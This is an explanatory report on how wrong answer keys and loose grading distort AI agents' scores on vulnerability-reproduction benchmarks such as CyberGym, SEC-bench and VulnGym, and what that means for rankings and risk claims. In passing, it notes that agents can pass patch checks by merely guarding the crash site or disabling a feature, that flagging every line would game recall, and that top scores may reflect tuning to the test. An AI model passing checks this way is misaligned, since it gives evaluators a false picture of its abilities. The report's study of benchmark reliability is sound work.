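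Some tasks have a correct answer key but still measure almost nothing. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve configurations of small models on ten tasks that CyberGym's builders recommend as a representative subset. In two of these tasks, the flaw is so easy to trigger that almost any submission passes, and the models succeeded in 68 of 72 attempts at them. Both tasks satisfy the before-and-after check. Ten tasks are too few to estimate how common such tasks are in the full test.

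### Commits that stop the crash without fixing the flaw

The search for a fixing commit treats a program that no longer crashes as repaired. But a developer can also stop a crash by changing the build settings or the small program that passes OSS-Fuzz's inputs to the library. These changes leave the flaw in place but keep the old input from reaching it.

Mei and colleagues estimate that 89.4% of the fixes in ARVO are right. They compared these fixes with those in OSV's records of OSS-Fuzz flaws and read 300 cases by hand, 100 each where the two sources agreed, partly agreed and disagreed. ARVO's commit was right in 97%, 93% and 63% of these cases, respectively. Weighted by group size, the accuracy of the OSV records was 82.9%, partly because they include fixes that maintainers reported by hand. Most of ARVO's wrong commits suppressed the crash without repairing the flaw.

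The true rate for all of ARVO may be lower than 89.4%. The comparison covered only the 2,219 flaws that appear in both sources, and these come from simpler programs, which average 0.83 dependencies compared with 4.05 across ARVO. Mei and colleagues also didn't require the crash they reproduced to match the type and location that OSS-Fuzz had recorded, so some crashes may come from a different flaw.

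The OSS-Fuzz records themselves contain more obvious errors. Mei and colleagues found about 1,519 wrong entries among 10,440, or 14.5%. Some crashes could not be repeated reliably, and some flaws had been fixed at a different time from the one recorded. In one case, OSS-Fuzz listed a README edit as the fix for a memory error in the image library libheif, but the developers didn't fix the error until nearly two years later. More than 300 flaws marked as fixed still crashed the newest version of the affected program.

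Errors like these should rarely reach CyberGym, because its builders reran every known input on the vulnerable and patched versions and dropped any task that didn't give the expected results. But this check can't detect a commit that only hid the crash, because the input no longer crashes the program, just as after a real repair.

### The builders' own checks

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to discard tasks whose commit message was too vague or covered several problems. They removed tasks that shared a fixing commit with another task, and similar programs with matching crashes. Two team members reviewed 300 examples, 150 that had been kept and 150 that had been discarded. Six of the kept descriptions (4%) lacked the information needed to locate the flaw, and ten of the discarded ones would have been usable. The reviewers found that every rewritten description preserved the technical content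 of the commit message.

As Wang and colleagues describe it, this review shows that the descriptions are informative and faithful to the commit messages. It doesn't show that those messages concern the right flaw, because an accurate rewording of the wrong commit's message would have passed.

The agents' failed attempts also revealed incomplete patches. Across all the original experiments, 759 inputs crashed the supposedly fixed versions. The team looked for crashes that resembled the original one, checked by hand whether they had the same cause, and found 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects. One was in GDAL, a library for map data, whose maintainers had needed three commits to repair a flaw, while the task had used only the first.

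For these 18 tasks, the team replaced the fixed version with the first version that repaired the flaw completely. This prevents correct inputs from failing, but a later version usually contains more repairs of other flaws, so an input that triggers one of those other flaws is more likely to pass.

Of the 759 inputs, 35 also crashed the newest versions of their programs, and the team traced these crashes to nine previously unknown flaws. The flaws had existed for at least 969 days on average. An agent that found one of them while working on a task got no credit, because both versions crashed. The team then ran agents on the newest versions of 431 projects without any descriptions and confirmed another 25 flaws, which brings the total to 34. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different counts, of 17 incomplete patches and ten flaws from the first experiment, but only nine and 25 add up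 to 34.)

The 18 incomplete patches are probably an undercount. The team could find one only if an agent happened to crash the fixed version in a similar way. Combined, all the models it tested with the same agent software solved 27% of the tasks.

### An audit of all 1,507 tasks

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked every task, whether or not an agent had exposed a problem. They defined the target flaw as the one that causes the reference crash, which is the crash triggered by the known input, and checked whether the description, the patch and the two versions of the program all matched that flaw.

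The language model deepseek-flash read each task's materials in two separate rounds with the same instructions. The two rounds gave the same answer for 1,400 tasks, or 92.9%. Two experts independently reexamined the other 107, and a third decided when they disagreed. Ding and Wu then drew 90 of the 1,400 agreed tasks, and two reviewers examined each one without knowing its label. The review overturned two of the 90 labels.

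After those corrections, 338 tasks (22.4%) had inconsistent materials:

| Finding | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 77.6% |
| A flaw that matches the description remains in the fixed version | 205 | 13.6% |
| The description and patch both point to another flaw | 110 | 7.3% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 0.9% |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | 0.6% |

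Ding and Wu consider the fix incomplete in 178 of the 205 tasks in the second row, because they count the remaining flaw as part of the target. About half of these fixes added a check that is too weak. In the others, the developers repaired one piece of code but left the same mistake in a copy of it or in a parallel branch. For example, the developers of rawspeed, a library for camera images, added a missing check to one of two branches and added it to the other only in a later commit. GLM-5.3's input for this task crashed the old version at the reference location, but it failed because it also crashed the fixed version, apparently through the unrepaired branch.

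The other 27 tasks have descriptions that are too broad. The developers may have fully repaired the target flaw, but another flaw that fits the description remains. These tasks need a narrower description, whereas tasks with an incomplete fix need a different fixed version.

A search for a fix that stops at the wrong commit would produce tasks like the 110 in the third row. In a task from the database Tarantool, for example, the crash occurred in the component that runs Lua programs, but the recorded fix removed unused code for handling a data format. In 39 of the 110, the fixed version still contains at least part of the target flaw, so the known input may have stopped crashing it for some other reason.

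Altogether, the patch points to the wrong flaw in 119 tasks, or 7.9%. Mei and colleagues' hand check implies that 10.6% of ARVO's fixes are wrong. The two figures are reasonably close, given that they come from different methods and different editions of the data, and that the filter on commit messages should have removed some commits that only changed build settings.

A misleading description can send an agent to the wrong place without affecting the check. For example, in a task from nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, the description names the wrong function. A wrong patch alone does no direct harm at Level 1, because the agent doesn't receive it and the grader doesn't use it. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, also reports mismatched descriptions and patches, and recommends newer tests such as *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which adds patching.

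### Whether accepted inputs hit the target

An input can trigger the wrong flaw even when the materials are consistent, so Ding and Wu ran a second test. They gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, one attempt at each task at Level 1, with a four-hour limit and no web access. The agent could test any number of inputs but had to choose one as its final answer. In 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks, the final answer passed the before-and-after check, a score of 85.3%. In another 149, it crashed both versions, and in the remaining 72, the agent submitted nothing valid or failed to crash the old version.

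Ding and Wu next worked out which flaw caused each crash. They first set aside 15 inputs that crashed the old version without producing a usable sanitizer report. They counted a passing input as a hit if its crash matched the reference crash in type and in the three innermost functions from the project's own code. This settled 782 cases. Of the remaining 638, they judged three with unusable reference reports themselves. For the rest, they used deepseek-flash to compare the crash reports and source code and judge whether both crashes had the same cause.

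Under the model's instructions, the cause of a crash mattered more than its location. In one task from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the agent's input crashed the program in a different place from the reference input, but it counted as a hit because the same invalid pointer caused both crashes.

| Agent's final input | Hit the target flaw | Hit another flaw | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
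| Crashed only the old version (passed) | 1,187 | 89 | 10 |
| Crashed both versions (failed) | 20 | 124 | 5 |

If a pass also requires a hit on the target, the score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. The lower score leaves out ten undecided passes, and counting them as hits would raise it to 79.4%.

The scores differ a lot between types of task:

| Finding about the task | Passed the check | Passed and hit the target | Passes that hit another flaw |
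|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 90.0% | 86.3% | 39 of 1,052 |
| Matching flaw remains in the fixed version | 71.7% | 61.5% | 19 of 147 |
| Description and patch point to another flaw | 63.6% | 34.5% | 28 of 70 |
| Only the description is misleading | 64.3% | 42.9% | 3 of 9 |
| Only the patch is wrong | 88.9% | 88.9% | 0 of 8 |
| All tasks | 85.3% | 78.8% | 89 of 1,286 |

In the notation used earlier for tests made of tasks, the share of defective tasks *q* is 22.4%, the pass rate *s* on sound tasks is 90.0%, and the pass rate *u* on defective ones is 69.2%. The defective tasks can therefore be passed, but less often than the sound ones, so the overall score is nearly five points lower than the score on sound tasks alone. Repairing the defective tasks wouldn't necessarily raise the overall score to 90%, because those tasks may involve harder projects or types of flaw, and Ding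 and Wu did not control for this.

Correcting every description and patch would still leave the 39 wrong-flaw passes in the first row. One comes from HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text. The target flaw is in the code for one kind of font table, but the agent's input triggered a different flaw in the code for another font format. The input passed because an unrelated change between the old and fixed versions also repaired that second flaw.

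### How far to trust these figures

The largest weakness is that nobody has independently checked the verdicts on which flaw an input hit. A match between two crash reports can be misleading, because different flaws can crash a program in the same functions. The language model could also treat one flaw as two or two as one, so its mistakes could push the score either way. Of the passes that went to review, 405 received the verdict "hit" and 89 "another flaw". If a tenth of the verdicts in each group were wrong, the corrected score would be 76.7%, lower than the published 78.8%, because there are more hits to overturn.

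The labels in the audit of task materials have more support, but the blind review covers them unevenly. Both errors it found were among 25 tasks labeled as having a matching flaw in the fixed version. In one, the fixed version already included a later repair. In the other, the remaining flaw was outside the function named in the description. At that rate, about 12 of the 149 agreed tasks of this type would have wrong labels, but the sample is small and the true rate could be as high as a quarter.

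The blind review also left out the 107 tasks on which the model's two rounds had disagreed. These difficult cases supplied 58 of the 205 labels of this type, more than a quarter.

The audit may also have missed some defective tasks. The reviewers found no missed problems in 40 of the 1,134 tasks with supposedly consistent materials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7.5%, or roughly 85 more defective tasks. The figure of 338 could therefore be too high or too low.

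Most of the audit also relied on reading code. Ding and Wu ran the programs for the examples they discuss in detail, but they didn't require a crash to conclude that a flaw remained in a fixed version. This helps explain why they found incomplete fixes in 217 tasks, including the 39 with a wrong description and patch, while Wang and colleagues had found and corrected only 18. Some of the 217 may have a flaw in the code that no input can reach. In the GLM-5.3 run, only 20 final inputs hit the target but failed because both versions crashed. Even if incomplete fixes caused all 20 failures, they lowered the agent's score by 1.3 percentage points.

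Flaws can also be hard to count. If a programmer copies a faulty function, the result could count as one flaw in two places or as two flaws. Ding and Wu usually count the copy as part of the target in their audit, but the model that reviewed the crashes may have applied a stricter standard. Among tasks with a matching flaw in the fixed version, 58 of the agent's inputs crashed both versions. The published totals imply that the model classified at least 33 of these as hitting a different flaw. Some may have triggered something unrelated, but others may have been classified this way because the audit and the crash review separated flaws differently.

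Finally, the scores come from one run of one model. Agents can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, as García-Carrasco and colleagues found when they ran each of their configurations three times. A different model might also produce more or fewer wrong-flaw passes. Readers therefore can't apply the 6.6-point drop to other models' CyberGym scores.

### What the agent was asked to do

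At Level 1, an agent has to find a flaw that fits a description, without seeing the reference crash. If the description is broad or concerns the wrong flaw, an agent that follows it and triggers a flaw other than the reference one has arguably done what the task asked. Ding and Wu accept that this can be a reasonable response and argue that a test should state whether it requires the reference flaw or any flaw that fits the description.

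This objection could explain many of the 89 wrong-flaw passes. Fifty of them are in tasks with inconsistent materials, including 28 where neither the description nor the patch matches the target. Counting all 50 as correct would put the score at 82.1%. But nobody has checked how many of those inputs fit their descriptions, and an agent may have crashed the program by accident.

The objection is weaker for the 39 passes in tasks where the description matches the target, but it could still apply to some of them. Ding and Wu looked for other matching flaws that remained in the fixed version, so a task would count as consistent if the old version had two flaws that fit the description and the developers repaired both. An agent could then pass by triggering either one.

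An agent can also lose credit when it triggers a flaw that matches the description but that the developers never repaired, because both versions then crash. This may have happened with some of the 124 failed inputs that hit another flaw. A score based on the descriptions could therefore be higher or lower than 85.3%. To grade that way, a person or model would have to compare each crash with the description. The system in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) includes a similar step, in which a model checks the agent's summary against the description before accepting an input.

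The best definition of success depends on the purpose of the test. A maintainer who wants to confirm a particular bug report needs an input that triggers that bug. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can break a program may care about any crash. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's own system scored 96.5% under this broader definition, which counts both target and non-target flaws. GLM-5.3 crashed the old version in 95.2% of the tasks, so the same answers score 78.8%, 85.3% or 95.2%, depending on what counts as success.

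## How other tests of AI agents check their answer keys

CyberGym's builders reran every known input on both versions of each program, but Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in more than a fifth of the tasks. Some other test builders also rebuild the programs and reproduce each flaw, while others set up vulnerable programs by hand, plant the flaws themselves, or have experts read the code. These methods leave different errors in the answer key, and several discard most of the records they start with.

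### Rebuilding and running each flaw

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from OSV records instead of OSS-Fuzz crashes. It selected 898 flaws in C and C++ programs that had both a detailed bug report and a sanitizer's crash report. For each flaw, one AI agent tried to compile the vulnerable version of the program, a second tried to produce an input that crashed it, and a third tried to prepare a patch that stopped the crash. All three steps succeeded for 200 flaws. Crashing the program was the hardest step, and succeeded for only 39.4% of the programs the agents had compiled.

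Reproducing each flaw removes records of flaws that don't exist and links to fixes that don't work. But AI agents wrote part of this answer key. When a bug report had no working input, they made one, and when no official fix worked, they wrote a patch. Two members of the team therefore inspected the results. They compared the agents' patches with the official ones, reran the inputs and corrected 17 cases by choosing a different starting version of the program. They also deleted official patches from the bug reports so that the agents taking the test couldn't copy them.

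SEC-bench grades inputs more strictly than CyberGym does. The crash must be of the right type and happen in an expected place, so an input that triggers an unrelated flaw will usually fail. But the rule can reject a correct input, because one flaw may crash a program in several places, as in the mruby task from CyberGym. The check on patches is looser. A patch passes if the program compiles and the known input no longer crashes it, so an agent could pass by disabling the faulty feature.

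*CyberGym-E2E* deals with this problem by also running the tests that each program's developers wrote. An AI agent found these tests and got them working, and a human expert then checked whether they covered the vulnerable code. The expert rejected 26% of the tasks that reached this review, leaving 615. The set later grew to 920 tasks from 139 projects.

In the full version of the test, the agent gets the source code and build tools but no description of a flaw. It has to find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program and repair the code. It passes if its patch stops that crash and the developers' tests still succeed. Comparing its patch with the maintainers' would be a worse check, because many successful agents repaired the same cause in a different place. But a small share of the passing patches only added a guard at the point of the crash and did not fix the underlying fault.

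Since an agent can pass by repairing any flaw, a wrong description can't lead it astray. The builders separately record whether its patch also stops the reference crash, the one that OSS-Fuzz found. These are the results on 920 tasks, with a limit of 90 minutes and $10 per task:

| Model | Found and repaired a flaw | Patch also stopped the reference crash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
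| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 points in one column and by less than two in the other. A grader who accepted only repairs of the listed flaw would count two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successful repairs as failures. Neither column depends much on the recorded fix, because the grader runs the inputs against the agent's own patch. The remaining weakness is in the developers' tests, which the expert checked for coverage of the code around the listed flaw. An agent that repairs a flaw elsewhere may therefore break a feature without failing any of them.

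Flaws in web applications rarely crash anything, so sanitizers are of little use there. For *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead built running copies of 80 vulnerable applications and libraries by hand. They wrote or adapted an attack for each one, along with a check that it had worked. They also inspected the agents' results themselves.

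That inspection lowered the agents' scores considerably. The team tested three agent programs with three models each and, in one task, gave them the exact location of the flaw. Depending on the combination, the agents wrote an attack that ran without errors in 25% to 70% of cases, but one that triggered the flaw in only 8.8% to 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on both measures when running in OpenHands, a program that lets a model work as a coding agent. Its score would have been more than three times as high if the graders had accepted any attack that ran without errors.

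### Flaws that nobody could reproduce

All three teams left out most of the flaws they began with:

| Test | Starting point | Tasks kept | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | 38,201 OSV records | 200 (0.5%) | No sufficiently detailed bug report |
| CyberGym-E2E, first edition | About 2,800 OSS-Fuzz flaws | 615 (22%) | Fixing commit's message vague or covering unrelated changes |
| Web study | 744 OSV records | 80 (11%) | Code repository larger than 30 MB |

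Discarding records can skew a test if the discarded flaws differ from the rest, as they appear to in SEC-bench. The agents reproduced and patched 21 of 34 candidate flaws in mruby but only 2 of 48 in PHP, a widely used programming language. mruby's share therefore rises from 4% of the candidates to 10.5% of the finished tasks, while PHP's falls from 5% to 1%. Lee and colleagues attribute PHP's low rate to its large and complicated code. For UPX, a program that compresses other programs, they blame complex flaws and bug reports that lacked detailed steps.

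The finished test therefore favors flaws with clear reports in simpler programs. These flaws are probably also easier for the tested agents, since language-model agents reproduced them. If an agent could solve 30% of the 200 flaws in the test but only 10% of the 698 that dropped out, its 30% score would be about twice its 14.5% success rate on all 898.

Some records may be rightly discarded, because nobody can reproduce a flaw that doesn't exist. But a failed attempt doesn't show that the record is wrong. On a sample of 50 candidates, a simpler system with a single agent completed all three steps for 7 flaws, while the three-agent system did so for 13, so at least six of the simpler system's failures were due to the system, not the records.

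In the web study, the size limit alone removed 520 of the 744 records. Liu and colleagues imposed it to keep the experiments manageable, but it probably also made the test easier. Within three attempts, their best agent reproduced 63% of the cases of prototype pollution, a type of flaw in JavaScript libraries that needs little setup. It reproduced none of the SQL injection flaws, which required a working database. Large applications are more likely to need databases and other services, although the team did not test any.

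The filter on commit messages in *CyberGym-E2E* probably also leaves few silent fixes in the test, because developers who fix a flaw silently tend to write the vague messages that lead the builders to drop a task. Starting from flaws with a known attack is also selective. Earlier work that Lee and colleagues cite found that only 4.2% of 75,807 CVE records had public exploit code within a year.

SEC-bench and CyberGym-E2E also cover only flaws that a sanitizer can detect, which are mostly memory errors. A missing permission check may let a stranger read private data without crashing the program, so test builders who want to include such flaws need another way to confirm them.

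### Experts who read the code

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) relied on expert readers for *VulnGym*. They began with 3,632 reviewed GitHub advisories for severe flaws and kept 184 (about 5%), from only 23 code repositories. Much of this cut was unrelated to label errors. The team wanted flaws published after the models' training cut-offs, so it kept only advisories from November 2025 to April 2026. It also required projects to have more than 10,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and dropped advisories if it couldn't establish which version of the code was vulnerable.

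The team turned these advisories into 408 entries. Each entry lists where an outsider can reach the flaw, where the flaw takes effect, and the code path between them. One advisory can have several entries because attackers may be able to reach the same flaw in different ways. According to *VulnGym and the Business-Logic Blindspot* (2026), 71.2% of the advisories concern errors in a program's rules, such as missing or faulty permission checks. Sanitizers would miss most of these errors.

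Two reviewers independently checked each VulnGym entry, and a third, more senior reviewer settled disagreements. Entries with mistakes were corrected and reviewed again. Agreement between the reviewers was high, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.87. An online article also titled *VulnGym* (2026) reports that people had checked 393 of the 408 entries (96.3%). The exact number is uncertain because Ji and colleagues sort only 380 "verified" entries by difficulty.

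These checks are more likely to catch errors in the locations and paths than errors in the advisories. The two reviewers judged each entry against the advisory's description, so both could accept a mistake in it. They also read the code without running an attack. They checked only the listed flaws, so the answer key can't show whether a repository contains others.

### Findings outside the list

In VulnGym's main task, an agent receives the repository and the advisory's title and description, then reports one or more entries. The score is the share of listed entries that the agent finds, or the share of advisories for which it finds at least one entry. A location counts as correct if it is in the right file and within five lines of the listed one.

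The scoring doesn't penalize reports outside the list, so an agent doesn't lose points for finding a real but unlisted flaw, as it would in most of the tests described earlier. But as *VulnGym and the Business-Logic Blindspot* points out, an agent that flagged every line would have perfect recall. The score can't distinguish a careful agent from one that reports a few correct findings among hundreds of wrong ones.

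Two of VulnGym's three narrower tasks penalize unlisted findings. The agent gets either the entry point, where an outsider can reach the flaw, or the place where the flaw takes effect, and must find the other. Every answer that doesn't match the listed one lowers its precision. On the hardest entries, the best precision was 11.1% for finding the entry point and 5.2% for finding where the flaw takes effect. Some unmatched answers may be right, for instance if the same entry point leads to a second flaw or the agent names a line six lines from the listed one. Ji and colleagues don't report checking these answers, so the figures may understate the agents' precision.

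The hardest group is also small, with 31 advisories, so one wrong advisory could change a score by about three percentage points. The best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, found at least one entry for seven of the 31, and the worst did so for two.

A test of how well agents dismiss false alarms can't ignore unlisted findings. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) tests agents on triage, which means sorting a static analysis tool's warnings into real flaws and false alarms. It takes its 299 real flaws from NVD records that link to a fixing commit, using the method behind CVEfixes. In a small earlier check, only about half of the CVEfixes labels were right.

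To collect false alarms, they ran the free edition of Semgrep's scanner on the code from just before each fix. They labeled a warning false if its type code differed from the one in the CVE record and the warning was outside any function with a known flaw. This produced 2,438 false alarms. If the NVD has the wrong type code for a flaw, a correct warning about that flaw in a neighboring function could be counted as a false alarm.

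Feiglin and Dar accept that some of these warnings may be real flaws that nobody has reported. They argue that such cases are rare because most scanner warnings are false alarms, and they cite an industry report that put the share at 91%. But if the remaining 9% of the 2,438 warnings labeled as false alarms were real, the answer key would mislabel about 219 flaws, compared with the 299 it lists. An agent that judged every case correctly would have a measured precision of only 58%. The true number of mislabeled flaws could be lower, since the filter removes some real ones, but only checking a sample by hand would show this.

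They also observe that stronger models have higher precision on the test, and infer that the label noise affecting precision is fairly small. This is weak evidence, because stronger models can have higher measured precision even when the answer key is very noisy.

The two groups of examples also come from different sources, so a system might tell them apart without understanding the code. Feiglin and Dar tested this with five simple classifiers, which had Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.15 to 0.26. They found this limited success reassuring, but the classifiers all scored higher than the best AI agent, which had 0.148. This suggests that a system trained on these examples could beat the agents by recognizing where an example came from, though the comparison is rough because the classifiers were trained on part of the dataset and tested on a smaller portion of it.

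### Environments built by hand

In CVE-Bench, agents attack web applications with known flaws, in settings that imitate real deployments. Its builders set up a small number of flaws by hand and, according to Lee and colleagues, limited the test to certain web frameworks, which makes the flaws easier to reproduce but the results less general. Another project with the same name reuses the labels from CVEfixes.

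A benchmark builder who has exploited a flaw in a running application knows the flaw is there, whatever version range the NVD gives. Deciding whether an agent's attack succeeded can be harder. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which gives guidelines for designing and scoring tasks. It describes CVE-Bench's scoring as particularly complex and reports that applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

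That figure measures how much the overestimate shrank, not the share of tasks with a wrong label. A fault in the scoring can inflate results even if every CVE record behind the test is accurate. The same work also found faults in tests outside security, including a test of customer-service agents that counted empty responses as successes. Such faults can misstate agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

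BountyBench covers finding a flaw, demonstrating it and patching it, and its builders also test whether the patched program still works. *CyberGym-E2E* notes that they prepared everything by hand, which limited them to 40 flaws from 25 projects. Each task is therefore worth 2.5 percentage points, and the score of an agent that passes half of them has a standard error of about eight points. Careful preparation may prevent many label errors, but having so few tasks makes the score depend more on chance.

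### Planted flaws

People who plant a flaw in code know where it is, so they don't need a database record, which could give the wrong version range or fixing commit. Microsoft, for example, has a private driver (a program that lets an operating system control a device) with 21 planted flaws. If the code stays private, a model also can't have read about the flaws during training, so the test builder doesn't need to rely on publication dates to rule that out.

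The answer key can still be incomplete, because the program may contain flaws that nobody planted. The key also has only 21 flaws, so a detector that found them all could still have a true success rate as low as about 87% on flaws of the same kind.

It is harder to know whether planted flaws resemble real ones. Feiglin and Dar cite a 2023 report by Delaitre and colleagues as evidence that static analysis tools are good at finding planted flaws but not real ones. These tools follow fixed rules, so the result may not apply to AI agents. But an agent could also find planted flaws more easily if they are simpler than real ones, or if the altered lines look out of place in the surrounding code. Missing a planted flaw is therefore clear evidence of a weakness, but an agent that finds one may not do as well on an ordinary program.

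### Questions and answers

In some security tests, which contain no programs, a model has to choose the right CWE code for a flaw, work out a severity score or answer factual questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight such tests, with 48,662 questions in total, by running ten models on them.

To find wrong answers in the keys, the team looked for questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. This flagged 1,140 questions. An automated checker that could search for sources then reviewed 998 of them:

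| Checker's verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The official answer is wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| Not a label error | 653 | 65.4% |
| Neither | 107 | 10.7% |

The 23.8% covers only questions the team chose because they looked suspicious, so it is not the error rate of the eight tests. The 238 errors amount to about 0.5% of all 48,662 questions. The true rate could be higher, since the method misses any question on which most models give the same wrong answer as the key. This could easily happen if the models and the people who wrote the question relied on the same outdated record. The checker may also have made mistakes.

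For some models, faults in the scoring software changed scores far more than wrong labels did. The software for RedSage-Bench cut off a model's output at the first line break, before Qwen3.6 could give an answer. Fixing this raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 percentage points. When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight tests with the same procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one test.

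The audit also compared similar tasks in two tests, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench. In two pairs of these tasks, the rankings of the ten models agreed only weakly, mainly because the tests had different rules on partial credit and on whether to accept another name for the same thing.

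## What label error does to rankings, trends and risk judgements about AI models

Companies cite CyberGym scores to show that AI models are improving, that one system beats another, or that a model needs stronger safeguards. Ding and Wu checked every task in the test, so anyone can now estimate how much of each claim could be due to wrong records.

### The rise in scores

When CyberGym appeared in 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 17.9%. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* announced 88.45% for MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialized AI agents. The security company TrendAI (2026) announced 97% in August, and TMTPost (钛媒体) reported 98.5% for a system from the Chinese company Ant Group in September.

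Label error of the measured size can't produce that rise. If all 338 inconsistent tasks counted as failures in 2025 and passes in 2026, they would add 22 points to the score, but the rise between Sonnet 4 and Mythos Preview was 65 points. Sonnet 4 passed at most 23% of the other 1,169 tasks, assuming all its passes were among them. Mythos Preview passed at least 78% of them, assuming it also passed every inconsistent task. If the audit missed another 85 defective tasks, the most that its blind review allows for, these figures become 25% and 76%.

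Inputs that trigger the wrong flaw can't explain the rise either. They made up 6.9% of GLM-5.3's passes. They would have to make up 78% of Mythos Preview's passes, about 11 times GLM-5.3's share, to bring it down to Sonnet 4's level.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because the early and late scores come from different kinds of system. Sonnet 4 was a single model in general-purpose agent software, whereas the latest leaders combine several models with tools built for this kind of task. Anthropic's own scores, which are easier to compare, rose from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. But *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in a later Anthropic document. A released model doesn't improve by itself, so the difference presumably comes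 from how Anthropic ran the test. With the higher score, the apparent gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview falls from 16 points to 9, although Mythos Preview might also have scored higher under the new conditions.

Epoch AI also combined about 15 security tests into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Much of the jump came from newer tests in which models write exploits, which are inputs or programs that use a flaw to do something unauthorized. CyberGym contributed little because its scores were already near the maximum, so its label errors have little effect on the seven-month estimate.

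However, label errors can hide progress once scores are high. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, only 0.7 points more than Mythos Preview. On a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, the success rate rose from 70.8% to 88.4%. The two tests measure different skills, so models may really have improved more at one than the other. But if many of the remaining CyberGym failures come from faulty tasks, a better model has few points left to gain there.

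### Gaps at the top

TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* lists the leading systems as of August 2026. Its own system scored 97.0%, and one from the Chinese company Sangfor scored 93.2%. The next four it lists scored between 90.8% and 91.2%, a spread of about six tasks. The standard error of a score near 91% is about 0.7 points, or 11 tasks, so chance alone could put those four in any order. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Mythos 5 was also about 11 tasks.

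TrendAI's lead over Sangfor was about 57 tasks, which is too many to put down to chance. Label error could explain it, though, since GLM-5.3 had 89 passes that hit the wrong flaw. If TrendAI's system had about 57 more such passes than Sangfor's, the two would have hit the target flaw equally often. Readers also have to trust the entrants to have run the test properly. According to TrendAI's Japanese announcement, teams evaluate their own systems and submit the results, and the University of California, Berkeley, which runs the leaderboard, did not rerun TrendAI's system to certify the 97%.

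The scoring rule can reverse much larger gaps. These are the shares of tasks in which each system passed the before-and-after check and in which it crashed the old program at all:

| System | Passed the check | Crashed the old program |
|---|---|---|
| MDASH | 91.0% | 96.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 99.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 95.7% |

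MDASH scores seven points higher than Mythos 5 in one column and three points lower in the other, though MDASH's two scores may come from different versions of the system. Comparing Microsoft's 96.5% with Sangfor's 93.2% would also give the wrong order, because only Sangfor's figure requires the fixed program not to crash.

Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better supported. To explain the whole 5.7-point lead, Mythos 5 would need about 86 more passes on the wrong flaw than Opus 4.8, which is nearly as many as GLM-5.3 had in total. Mythos 5 also did better on tests that don't use CyberGym's descriptions or fixes, including the Firefox test, where Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in only 8.8% of trials.

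### Is there a ceiling?

depthfirst argues that a test can run out of useful information before anyone reaches 100%. Its staff found failures caused by the grading software, by crashes that the grader did not recognize, by inputs that triggered another flaw, and by mismatched descriptions and patches. In their view, these create a "noisy practical ceiling", and the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the test more than greater skill. Epoch AI made a similar judgement when it built its index. It found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague and treated 95% as the highest achievable score, though it suspected that even this was too generous.

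The later scores rule out a strict limit at 95% and show that inconsistent tasks are rarely impossible. GLM-5.3 passed 234 of the 338 inconsistent tasks with one attempt at each. TrendAI's system failed about 47 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 291 of the 338. Ant Group's system, which scored 98.5%, must have passed at least 315.

A system can pass a faulty task without reproducing the target flaw. GLM-5.3 hit a different flaw in 40% of its passes on tasks where both the description and patch were wrong, compared with 3.7% on tasks with no inconsistency. If a system passed all 1,507 tasks and hit the wrong flaw at GLM-5.3's rate in each category, about 119 of its passes would be on the wrong flaw. It would score 100% but reproduce only about 92% of the target flaws. This is a rough estimate from one model, and a system that tries many more inputs could have a different rate.

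TrendAI describes a before-and-after pass as proof that an input targets the specific bug the developers fixed, but Ding and Wu's results contradict this. The contradiction matters for TrendAI's own score because its system solved about 30% of its tasks by fuzzing, without a language model. Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs until one makes it crash. TrendAI started from inputs that had worked on related flaws, which may help the fuzzer reach the right flaw, but fuzzing doesn't check whether a crash matches the written description.

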